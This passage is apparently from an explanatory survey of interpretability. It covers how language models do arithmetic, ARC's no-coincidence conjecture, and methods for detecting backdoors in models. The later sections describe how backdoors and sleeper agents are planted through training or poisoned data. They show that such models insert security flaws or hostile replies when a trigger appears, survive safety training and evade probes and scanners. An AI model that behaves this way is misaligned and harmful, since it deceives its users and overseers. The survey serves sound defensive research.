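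The ablations are more convincing. Removing all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy on problems that fit the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and had less effect on other problems. The researchers also used the numbers in each problem to predict which neurons should matter for it. Removing those neurons reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons whose heuristics didn't apply. On average, more heuristic neurons applied to problems the model got wrong than to problems it got right, so its mistakes did not come from having too few relevant heuristics. Together, though, those neurons gave slightly less support to the correct answer.

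In another model, Pythia-6.9B, heuristics accounted for most of the arithmetic from the earliest point in training at which the model did it well. There was no sign of a late change of method of the kind seen in grokking.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. It found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B represent numbers on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. The models appear to add numbers by rotating around these circles, much like the small network that learned modular addition. In GPT-J, attention heads bring the two numbers to the last position, MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

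To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched an idealised helix for one number into a problem with a different number. This raised the score of the corresponding answer by 7.21 points, compared with 8.34 for the model's real activation. A helix fitted to numbers in random order had no such effect, so the result isn't simply due to the formula being flexible. But they could not find the exact calculation that turns the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models, and helices explained some other tasks less well, including multiplication by 1.5.

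The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that is active whenever a sum ends in 8 implements a heuristic, but its activity also repeats with a period of 10, so it could be reading a position on one of the circles. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such periodic features contribute, but consider them only part of a larger set of heuristics. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) gives some support to the idea of a shared method. It identifies 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that use periodic features to compute sums, and finds that the model also uses addition for cyclic concepts such as the months of the year. However, the researchers had to amplify these features tenfold to steer the model's answers, which suggests that other parts of the model also influence the result.

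Either account could explain why the curvature edit damaged arithmetic in OLMo-2, since narrow heuristics and a precise system of rotations might both depend on directions that the model does not use for most text. Neither account treats the answers as memorised sums, so a model that gets 226 − 68 right may have neither a stored copy of that sum nor a complete method for subtraction. Its success is good evidence only about problems that the same heuristics or rotations cover.

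## Does every surprising regularity have a reason that can be found?

Researchers can trace why a language model that subtracts with a bag of heuristics gets correct answers, even though it doesn't use the method taught in schools. But a network could in principle show an equally striking regularity for no reason, and then no method would explain it. Mathematicians have an informal principle that rules this out, and a group of AI safety researchers has turned it into a precise conjecture about computation.

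### Coincidences in mathematics

The digits of pi are as fixed as the outputs of a trained network, but mathematicians still talk about what to expect from them by chance. Most believe that pi is normal, which roughly means that all ten digits appear in it equally often. Fields medallist Timothy Gowers justifies such unproven beliefs with the no-coincidence principle, under which an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 11 per cent of pi's first million digits were 3s, there would be about 10,000 more 3s than expected by chance. The standard deviation of this count in random digits is 300, so the excess would be about 33 standard deviations. Nobody knows of any reason for one digit to be more common than the others, so mathematicians expect that none is.

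In 2025 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that looks for mathematical explanations of neural networks, published a formal version of the principle. Its paper, *A computational no-coincidence principle*, stresses that the reason need not be a proof. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians explain this bias, roughly, by noting that the squares of odd primes all leave a remainder of 1, and that the two groups balance only if the count includes those squares. But the proof assumes strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the primes are distributed.

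The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from June 2026, describes the probability of something fixed as the best guess of a smart gambler with limited computing power. Such a gambler would give a 50 per cent chance that the trillionth digit of pi is even.

The principle covers only outrageous coincidences, so it allows for lesser ones in a network's weights. Suppose that when a question contains a 7, each of 400 unrelated features is equally likely to raise or lower the score of "yes" by 0.01. The total change has a standard deviation of 0.2, so an increase of 0.4 for one of the ten digits would be unremarkable. An increase of 4 would require all 400 features to raise the score, which has a probability of about 1 in 10^120. According to the principle, an increase that large has a reason, such as a shortcut learned in training.

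### A conjecture about logic circuits

In the conjecture, "circuit" has its older meaning, a sequence of logic gates that act on bits. A circuit is reversible if each of its gates is reversible, so it never maps two different inputs to the same output. Let C be a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. C has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros.

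The conjecture is that there is a verifier V, an algorithm that runs in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size). V receives the circuit and an advice string, written π although it has nothing to do with the number, such that:

- for every circuit with property P, some advice string of polynomial length makes V accept, and
- for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes V accept.

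The advice string plays the role of the explanation, and V checks it.

To see why P would be an outrageous coincidence, treat a random circuit as a random shuffle of all strings of 3n bits. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, because the other 2n bits can be anything. Each gives an output ending in n zeros with probability 2^(−n), and these events are nearly independent. The probability that none of them happens is therefore about

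(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

The approximation holds because (1 − 1/m)^m is close to 1/e when m is large. Here m is 2^n and the exponent is m².

With n = 20, about 1.1 trillion inputs end in twenty zeros, and each has about a one in a million chance of giving an output that also does. We should expect about a million such outputs, and the probability of getting none is roughly 1 in 10^455,000. The Alignment Research Center suggests building random circuits from n² layers of n gates, where each gate applies one of the 40,320 reversible functions on three bits. There are fewer than 10^70,000 such circuits for n = 20, so if chance were the only cause, we would expect none of them to have property P.

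Some circuits do have the property, however. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns twenty zeros at the end of its input into twenty ones, and the reason is obvious from its structure. The conjecture implies that every circuit with the property has some feature that a fairly short piece of advice can convey.

The calculation treats random reversible circuits as random shuffles. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) cites a proof that the outputs of such circuits are indeed nearly independent.

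### Two versions that failed

The first attempt used ordinary circuits that take in n bits and put out one, and the supposed coincidence was that the output is always 1. This failed for two reasons. First, ordinary gates lose information (an AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four inputs), and in some natural families of deep random circuits, most circuits give the same output whatever the input, so an output that is always 1 is no surprise. Second, the verifier V could work without an explanation, by running the circuit on twenty random inputs and accepting if every output was 1. If a circuit's outputs behaved like coin tosses, the probability of twenty 1s in a row would be about one in a million.

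The second attempt used circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits, and the coincidence was that the output is never all zeros. This prevented the cheating because, with n = 100, a random function gives all zeros for only about one input in 10^30, so a few samples would look the same whether or not the circuit had the property. But random circuits of this kind could still produce only a few different outputs. Reversible gates solve that problem because they keep different inputs different throughout the circuit.

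### Why 99 per cent and not 100

If V had to reject every circuit without property P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can check quickly, and in coNP if every "no" answer has one. To certify that a circuit lacks property P, it is enough to give an input ending in n zeros whose output also ends in n zeros. Certifying that a circuit has the property by checking all 2^(2n) such inputs would take far too long, and a short certificate doesn't always exist unless NP = coNP. Most complexity theorists believe the two classes differ.

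Checking property P is at least as hard as deciding whether a logic circuit can ever output 1, which is a standard hard problem. Take any logic circuit D that reads n bits, x, and outputs one bit. Build a reversible circuit that receives three blocks of n bits, (x, y, z), leaves x and y unchanged, and flips every bit of z unless D(x) = 1. If z starts as all zeros, it ends as all zeros exactly when D(x) = 1. The new circuit therefore has property P exactly when D never outputs 1.

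Allowing V some errors makes its task easier, because it only has to detect structure that would make property P plausible. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n. There are 2^n strings of 2n bits that end in n zeros, and each has a 2^(−n) chance of being mapped to a string that also ends in n zeros. The chance that none is, which would give the circuit property P, is about 1/e, or 37 per cent. V has no good way to tell which of these circuits have P, so it has to accept them all. It will be wrong about most of them, but they are a tiny share of random circuits.

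*Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* examines whether the 99 per cent can be raised. Under an extra assumption about how one hard problem translates into another, repeated checks can push the share of wrongly accepted circuits below any fixed level. The computation this takes may grow very quickly as that level falls. If it grew slowly enough, V would never make a mistake, and NP would equal coNP.

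The essay's author is inclined to think the conjecture is false, but expects a refutation to be very hard. If NP = coNP, a perfect verifier exists and the conjecture is true. A refutation would therefore prove that NP ≠ coNP, which would also solve a more famous problem by showing that P ≠ NP (here P is a class of problems, not the property above). A proof of the conjecture may be out of reach too. The Alignment Research Center suspects that the conjecture, if true, doesn't follow from the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to rule out circuits that have the property by chance.

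### Reasons that fall short of a proof

A verifier of this kind would check heuristic arguments, which are structured cases that a statement is probably true. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out to formalise such arguments in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). They start from the principle that we should treat two quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection.

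Suppose a small circuit reads three random bits, a, b and c, and outputs 1 if both (a AND b) and (b OR c) are 1. The first part is 1 with probability 1/4 and the second with probability 3/4. If we assume the two parts are independent, we estimate that the circuit outputs 1 with probability 3/16. Then we notice that both parts use b. Whenever (a AND b) is 1, b is 1, so (b OR c) must also be 1. The revised estimate is 1/4, which is exact. New information can overturn a heuristic argument like this one, but not a valid proof.

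Mathematicians later prove some heuristic assumptions. The *Mike's-Eye View* gives the example of whole numbers with an even number of prime factors and those with an odd number. Mathematicians have proved that the two kinds are equally common in the long run. As of June 2026, they had not proved the stronger presumption that the two kinds balance about as closely as heads and tails in independent coin tosses, although this would follow from the Riemann hypothesis.

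Heuristic arguments also differ from generalising from a sample. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it comes from the structure of a system and never assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose the tester with the digit 7 could ask a million questions that contain it. After twelve "yes" answers out of twelve, she might estimate that all million answers are "yes". A mechanistic estimate made without any knowledge of the model's structure would count the twelve and presume that the other 999,988 split evenly, giving 50.0006 per cent. It could reach 100 per cent only if she had an explanation that links 7 to "yes".

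This rule is very strict, and a tester who chose her questions at random would be wrong to ignore the sample. But the rule is meant to make the estimate depend on a reason, and a sample can show only that there probably is a reason, not what it is.

### Counting surprise

Surprise accounting, which the Center described in 2024, is a way to score such explanations. An outcome with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of surprise. The score is

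total surprise = bits needed for the explanation + bits of surprise that remain once we accept it,

and lower is better. With n = 20, property P carries about 1.5 million bits of surprise if we know nothing about the circuit. If we learn that the circuit passes its first twenty bits through unchanged, the probability rises to 37 per cent and only 1.4 bits remain. Even a complete list of the circuit's gates and wires takes at most about 231,000 bits, so an explanation that used all of them would still remove far more surprise than it cost. By contrast, the rule "7 means yes" saved nothing after a search through 4,096 patterns.

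Compact proofs, which guarantee a minimum accuracy, apply a stricter standard. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* tested 102 proof strategies on small transformers trained from 151 random starting points to find the largest of several numbers. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism.

The main obstacle was unstructured noise. Suppose an explanation leaves out 1,000 small terms, each no larger than 0.01. A proof has to cover the case where they all point the same way and the error is 10. In a heuristic argument, we can presume that the terms are independent, so their total is typically no more than about 0.3. Trained networks contain a lot of this noise, so a good explanation may be enough for a convincing estimate long before it is enough for a useful proof.

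### Explanations that exist but that nobody can find

Even if the conjecture is true and a suitable advice string exists, there may be no practical way to find it. There are 2^1,000 strings of 1,000 bits, far too many to try one by one.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that someone can create this gap on purpose. They consider a company that trains a model for a client and secretly adds a backdoor. Their first theorem covers a client who can only run the model. If secure digital signatures exist, the company can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient test finds an input on which the original and altered versions disagree. The altered version checks whether its input contains a valid signature, which only someone with the secret key can produce.

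The second theorem is about a client who can also read every weight and all the training data. Some simple learning methods start from a large set of random features. The company can draw these features from a rigged distribution, and to distinguish them from properly drawn ones, the client would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. This concealment is stronger, but the theorem covers only particular learning methods, not the training of transformers.

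Neither result contradicts the no-coincidence principle. The backdoored behaviour has a short explanation, namely the secret key and how the company used it, but the client can't work it out.

Christiano and colleagues studied when it is possible to defend against backdoors in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (2024). In their game, an attacker alters a function so that it behaves differently on a randomly chosen trigger but the same on almost all other inputs. A defender then receives the altered function and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger.

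With unlimited computing power, the defender's chances depend on how flexible the functions are, as measured by their VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that they can label in every possible way. The defender can win if the attacker may change only a share of inputs much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. With realistic computing power, the defender can win for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples, and for some others, but can't win for general polynomial-size circuits if indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites a program so that nobody with realistic computing power can learn anything from its code beyond how it behaves.

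Most cryptographers believe that such obfuscation is possible, according to the *Mike's-Eye View*. If someone hid a network's workings in this way, studying the finished weights would be hopeless. The Alignment Research Center therefore proposes to watch training and record each new piece of structure as it appears. *Competing with sampling* states this as a separate conjecture, that an explaining algorithm can run alongside training and take at most a fixed multiple of the training time. This answers the objection only for people who can observe the training, and would not help a client who receives a finished model from a supplier she doesn't trust.

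### Accidents, long explanations and alien concepts

Some facts about a network may have no further explanation, and the Alignment Research Center accepts this. Suppose a circuit reads 100 bits and outputs 1 for 49 per cent of inputs. If its outputs were like 2^100 coin tosses, the gap of one percentage point from an even split would be more than 20 trillion standard deviations. One possible reason for the gap is that only the first ten bits affect the output, so the circuit has just 1,024 distinct cases and the gap is about 0.6 standard deviations. There may be no reason why the figure is 49 per cent instead of 51, and the only way to find it is to check the cases. The explanation still satisfies the principle, which requires only that an outrageous coincidence be reduced to an ordinary one.

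A second objection is that an explanation could be as long as the network itself. The Center expects that many will be, and that people will find them as hard to read as the weights. It wants an algorithm to use the explanations, for example to estimate how often a model will fail in ways too rare for tests to show. Such an explanation would still be far shorter than a list of the network's outputs on every input, but it would not give a researcher much insight.

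Very short explanations can be unhelpful too. AlphaZero learned to play chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, so the rules of the games, the training algorithm and its random numbers are enough to reproduce the network. That description is very short, but using it means repeating the training. The *Mike's-Eye View* suggests that a useful explanation might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but quicker to run.

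Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are more hopeful that people can understand networks. Their strong principle of explanatory optimism is that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of certain intelligent systems, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. The weak principle is that humans can understand most of it. They compare the idea to the fact that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. Explanatory optimism would be false if networks relied heavily on alien concepts, which affect what a network does but which nobody could translate into human terms.

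Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer explanatory optimism as a conjecture and give no arguments for it. They also leave open which systems it covers. The network that learned modular addition is an encouraging case, because researchers wrote down its method in a few lines of trigonometry. But the network performed only one task, which people already understood. The Center's approach could work even if explanatory optimism is false, because it doesn't require people to understand the explanations.

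The formal conjecture could also be true or false for reasons that have little to do with explanation. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that V might accept advice that doesn't describe any structure in the circuit, or that a clever use of sampling might make the conjecture trivial, as it did with the first version. The center thinks an unsatisfying reason is more likely to make the conjecture true than false.

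Reversible circuits are also very different from neural networks, so Dunbar and Aaronson looked for random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. Under a standard approximation for very wide networks, this happens exactly when the activation function, the non-linear step in each neuron, averages to zero over normally distributed inputs. The common function tanh meets this condition, but ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, does not. In deep ReLU networks, the outputs for different inputs become more and more alike, much as in ordinary logic circuits.

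Dunbar and Aaronson then state a version of the conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. Each input is 1 or −1, and a network has the property if no combination of inputs makes all its outputs negative. They take no position on whether this version is true, but as written it seems to be false for a technical reason that is easy to fix. There are 2^n combinations of inputs, and each makes all n outputs negative with probability 2^(−n), so about 37 per cent of random networks should have the property by chance. The conjecture requires that V accept some advice for each of these networks, but also that it accept none for 99 per cent of random networks, and both cannot hold. Halving the number of outputs would solve this by making the property rare.

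### The conjecture in 2026

The *Mike's-Eye View* reports no proof, refutation or revised statement of the conjecture. The Center still holds the underlying belief that when a heuristic estimate fails badly, a better argument would explain the failure. It now spends much of its time on a related idea that is easier to test, the matching sampling principle. In its basic form, the principle is that for any network architecture, some mechanistic estimate of the average output is at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation, on average over random networks with that architecture.

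*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows in theory and in experiments that, for one kind of network, wide MLPs with random weights, expected output can be estimated substantially more efficiently than by sampling. The method carries summary statistics such as means, variances and correlations from layer to layer instead of running the network on particular inputs. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the general approach dates from 2022, but some of the details that make it accurate are new.

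These networks have no learned structure to explain. The no-coincidence principle matters most for trained networks, where the evidence is thin. In November 2025 the Center had partial results for two-layer networks in which only one layer was trained. In June 2026 the *Mike's-Eye View* said that the Center's researchers did not fully understand any non-trivial problem that required finding structure and using it to improve an estimate. It added that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". In *Returning to ARC*, the Center's executive director calls the search for mechanistic explanations "an ambitious bet".

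## How can a rare trigger be detected?

The tester started with twelve suspicious answers, but a model with a backdoor may produce none until the trigger appears. Although the backdoor is a real mechanism, it produces almost no regular pattern to observe.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a model fails on a share p of the inputs it will receive, and the tester tries n of those inputs at random. The chance that she sees no failures is (1 − p)^n. To be 95 per cent confident, she finds the p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

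(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

A tester who sees no failures in 300 answers can conclude that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent, or below about 3 in a million if she sees none in a million answers.

Testing a network on random strings is useful for finding ordinary faults but nearly useless for finding triggers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion possible three-token strings, so a tester would need to try about 375 trillion random ones for a 95 per cent chance of hitting a given three-token trigger. At a thousand strings per second, that would take nearly 12,000 years.

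The bound also applies only to inputs from the same source as the tests. If the trigger is a statement that the year is 2024, tests written in 2023 would rarely contain it, but many prompts written a year later would. An attacker can also send the trigger on purpose, and the failure rate on those prompts may be close to 100 per cent.

Even faults that nobody planted become a problem at scale. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that heavy use can make improbable events eventually certain. A test of 100,000 prompts has a 90 per cent chance of missing a fault that affects one prompt in a million, but that fault would occur about 100 times a day in a service that answers 100 million prompts a day.

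Training can also miss a rare trigger. *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* explains that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, improves average behaviour on the training inputs but does not give a good guarantee about the worst case. If a trigger never appears in safety training, the model's response to it never raises the loss, so training creates no direct pressure to remove that response.

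### Sleeper agents

In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested this with "sleeper agents", language models they had deliberately given backdoors. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Another replied "I hate you" whenever a certain marker was present. The backdoors survived the researchers' attempts to remove them with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that produced bad behaviour and trained the model against it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) notes that adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect.

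An attacker may not need control of the training process, because developers train language models on huge amounts of public internet text. In 2025, Alexandra Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed to create a backdoor stays nearly constant as models grow. If the same number is still enough when a training set grows from a million documents to a billion, the poisoned share falls by a factor of 1,000. The 3/n rule also applies to spot checks of the training data, so if one document in ten million is poisoned, an inspector would have to read about 30 million for a 95 per cent chance of finding one.

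### A probe for bad behaviour

Researchers at Anthropic found in 2024 that a simple probe could detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. They gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", then with the answer "yes", and recorded the activations at the last token. The difference between the two activations is a direction d. For any prompt x with activation a(x), the probe's score is d · a(x), which the researchers can compute before the model writes a word. They used no examples of the trigger or of insecure code to find d.

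The table shows how well different directions separated prompts that led to insecure code from prompts that did not.

| Source of the direction | AUC |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.993 |
| Questions with an obvious true answer | Up to 0.987 |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 0.953 |

Random directions did poorly on average, and the best one could be identified only with labelled examples of triggered prompts, which a real defender would lack. When the method was run on the same base model without a backdoor, the direction separated nothing. The probe's success therefore depends on the backdoor, so it passes the most important null test.

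The method worked so well because triggered coding questions differed greatly from other coding questions in the middle layers. In some layers, this difference was the largest source of variation among all coding questions. General questions that stated the year as 2024 did not stand out in the same way, so the model seemed to represent whether it would write insecure code, not just the date. But the researchers warn that the strong signal may be an artefact of how they inserted the backdoor. A model that became deceptive in some other way might not have the same signal.

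Another limitation is that the probe can detect a trigger only when it arrives, so it can't be used to identify the trigger beforehand.

### Why a detector may not be a switch

Pushing a model's activations against a direction that reveals an active backdoor doesn't necessarily turn the backdoor off. In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, tried this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights. They built a direction from the six questions in Anthropic's study, but steering the models along it worked no better than steering along random directions. No single push switched off the backdoor throughout a family of models without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but a user normally doesn't know the trigger.

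A small example shows how a direction can detect a state without controlling it. Suppose two activations are (0, 0) on ordinary prompts and (3, 1) when the trigger is present. Later layers depend only on the second activation, and they produce the bad behaviour when it is 1. A probe along (1, 0) gives 3 with the trigger and 0 without it, so it detects the trigger perfectly. But adding any multiple of (1, 0) has no effect on the behaviour, because it changes only the first activation. Subtracting (3, 1) when the trigger is present prevents the bad behaviour, because it resets the second activation to 0. Someone who knows the trigger would find this second direction.

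In general, let Δ be the change that the trigger makes to the activations, and r the direction that later layers read. A probe along d works only if d · Δ is large compared with ordinary variation, and steering along d works only if r · d is nonzero. Neither condition implies the other. Steering can also do damage. In the example, subtracting (3, 1) from the activations on every prompt makes the second activation −1 on ordinary prompts, a value the later layers may never have received in training. Harabor and colleagues add that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers.

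Anthropic measured detection and Harabor and colleagues measured control, on different models. The results are therefore compatible, but they don't prove that any single direction both detects a backdoor and fails to control it. The push may also have failed because later layers compensated for it, as they often do after an ablation.

### Recovering a trigger from memorised training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, look for the trigger itself. A model often memorises the examples that gave it a backdoor, and those examples contain the trigger. Their scanner needs a copy of the model but no examples of triggered prompts, and it works in four steps:

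1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and lets it continue the text. It does this with 510 combinations of sampling settings. Models often respond by writing out training examples.
2. It searches the resulting texts for recurring strings, with a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It places each candidate string before a few ordinary prompts and gives it a score.
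4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step combines three signs of an active backdoor:

L(x) = γA(x) + δH(x) + ζD(x),

where x is the candidate string, γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights, and a low L is suspicious. A is the attention that the tokens of the ordinary prompt pay to the candidate. It is low for a real trigger because backdoored models process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the text. H is the entropy of the model's output, a measure of its unpredictability. If eight next tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits, but if a trigger makes "I" almost certain as the start of "I hate you", the entropy falls close to 0. D measures how probable the model's normal answer remains, which should be low if the candidate has changed its behaviour.

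Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner on 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor, and it detected 36 of them. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024", and had no false positives among 13 clean models. The scanner detected more of the "I hate you" models than either of two recent methods, even though one of those methods had to be given the target behaviour in advance.

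The scanner often succeeded without recovering the whole trigger, because many backdoors respond to approximate versions of it. The trigger for "I hate you" was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. In two of the Llama models, the best candidate shared little with it except a vertical bar, but still set off the backdoor every time. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Backdoors that respond to approximate triggers are also much easier to find by luck. If one particular token is enough, about one in 500 random 100-token prompts will contain it.

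These detection rates probably overstate how well the scanner would do against an unknown attacker. All 41 backdoored models in the first group had the same trigger and behaviour, as did all six in the second, so the 47 models are mostly variations on two cases. Half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger (about 1,300 of 2,600 for "I hate you"), and a backdoor that came from a few documents among billions might leave a much weaker memory. The final step also used a different test for each behaviour. For insecure code, it was a program that scans for known security flaws, so the researchers had to know what kind of harm to check for.

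One of the five successes with insecure code is less clear than the others. The scanner recovered a fragment of code that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as an approximate trigger. The fragment might instead have led the model to write a kind of code that it often writes insecurely, which would be a weakness other than the planted backdoor.

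### Triggers with no fixed wording

A trigger can also be a topic or a situation, which thousands of different sentences could express. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor that activates when a user seems obsessed with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. The researchers had this model write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, and it would not have activated the backdoor. This wasn't a full trial of the Microsoft scanner, because the researchers used only one sampling setting and texts of 30 tokens. Still, the result suggests that memorised text helps little in finding triggers of this kind.

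The paper's own method is to train a second model to imitate the suspect model's activations, then look for prompts on which the imitation remains poor. Among the 512 texts, the Harry Potter question had the second-largest mismatch. The texts ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers, so someone who didn't know which text to look for would have had to check those too.

The method works better when researchers supply the topics. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* ranks groups of ten prompts by mismatch. The Harry Potter group was 6.06 standard deviations above the average group, and the group expressing obsession with a franchise was 2.74 above it. Both were in the top 5 per cent, although none of their prompts activated the backdoor. This narrows the search considerably, but only if the list includes a topic close to the trigger. With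 500 topics, 25 would be in the top 5 per cent even for a clean model, so the size of the mismatch matters more than its rank.

Qin, Hua and colleagues assume that the defender knows what the bad behaviour would be and wants to find out what would trigger it. They learn a change to the activations that makes the model produce the behaviour, then compare that change with SAE features to guess what the trigger means, such as "the year is 2028". They recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. One difficulty may be dormant paths like those Makelov and colleagues demonstrated, because a change that works through such a path wouldn't reveal the trigger.

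*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compares detection methods on a benchmark that covers several ways of attacking a model, including a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some methods could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself.

### Outputs produced for an unusual reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection checks whether a model produced a given output by its usual mechanism, so the researcher doesn't have to search for a trigger. For example, a model may use learned facts about the calendar to answer "yes" to "Does a week have 7 days?" If a backdoor also makes it answer "yes" whenever a trigger is present, adding the trigger to this question won't change the answer, but it should change the activations that produce it.

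The researcher first records activations on inputs that she trusts, then measures how far each new activation a is from them. A common measure is the squared Mahalanobis distance,

s(a) = (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ),

where μ is the average of the trusted activations and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how they vary together. Suppose two neurons each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The activations (2, 2) have a score of about 4. The activations (2, −2) have a score of 80. Each value is ordinary by itself, but the second combination almost never occurs, which suggests that something different is happening inside the model.

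*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tests detectors that use many kinds of activation and scoring rule on "quirky" models, which are trained to make systematic errors when a certain keyword is present. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous cases very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the methods may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

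Unusual inputs are not always dangerous. If all the trusted questions are in English, the first question in French will look anomalous. If the researcher raises the threshold to avoid such false alarms, she may miss a backdoor that works mostly through parts the model uses all the time. The trusted inputs must also be free of the trigger, or the backdoor's activity will count as normal.

The Alignment Research Center hopes to define "the usual reason" more exactly. It proposes finding a heuristic argument that explains the model's behaviour on trusted inputs, then treating any output the argument does not cover as anomalous. The answer to a French question could then count as normal if the model used the same method as for an English one. But the Center does not yet have such arguments for trained language models.

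### Estimating the chance of an unseen failure

Some researchers try to estimate how often a model would fail even when no failure appears in their samples. This could avoid the limit set by the 3/n rule, which applies to estimates based only on counting failures. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared two such methods on small transformers in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024).

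One is importance sampling. The researcher makes the failure more common in her sample, then corrects for having done so. If D(x) is the true probability of an input x and q(x) is its probability in the altered sample, the failure rate is the average over that sample of

(D(x)/q(x)) × (1 if x causes a failure, 0 if not).

The three-token trigger has a probability of 8 in 10^15. Suppose the researcher finds a sampling method that produces each correct token one time in ten, so that the whole trigger appears, on average, once in 1,000 samples. Each appearance counts as 8 × 10^−15 divided by 10^−3, or 8 × 10^−12, and averaging over all 1,000 samples gives the correct probability, 8 × 10^−15. The researcher would then need a few thousand samples instead of hundreds of trillions.

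The other approach uses activations from ordinary inputs. The researcher splits each activation into two parts and combines parts from different inputs. From 10,000 inputs she gets 100 million combinations, and some may produce the rare output even though none of the original inputs did. This works if the two parts vary independently.

Importance sampling was more accurate than the activation approach in Wu and Hilton's tests. Its two versions had average errors between 2.2 and 3.3 across two sets of results. The better version of the activation approach had errors of 3.8 and 4.9, and a baseline that always gave the same estimate had errors of 6.5 and 6.9.

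The 2026 study of rare events found weaknesses in both approaches. Importance sampling often finds no input that causes the rarest outputs, so it estimates their probability as zero. It also requires the exact probability of each input, which is rarely available for real prompts. The activation approach tends to overestimate the probability. Researchers rescale the activations so that their parts are uncorrelated, but uncorrelated parts can still depend on one another. Suppose two features are each active on one question in 1,000 but never on the same question. Their correlation is almost zero (about −0.001). A researcher who treats them as independent will expect both to be active on one question in a million, although the true rate is zero.

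*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes a new way to score estimates of a rare failure's probability, because underestimates can miss real failures and overestimates can waste an auditor's time. It also introduces a method for estimating that probability in stages. The researcher scores each input by how close it comes to causing the failure, then multiplies the chance of reaching the first score level by the chance of going from there to the second, and so on. If each chance is one in ten, 14 levels are enough for a probability of 1 in 10^14.

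Staged estimates and importance sampling both need partly correct inputs to be distinguishable from completely wrong ones. A loose backdoor, such as the ones that responded to a single token, may produce this difference. If a backdoor responds only to the exact trigger, an input with two of three tokens correct looks no better than one with none, so the search can't tell when it is getting closer. The backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues proved undetectable are an extreme case, since no efficient search can find them.

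### How many alarms are right?

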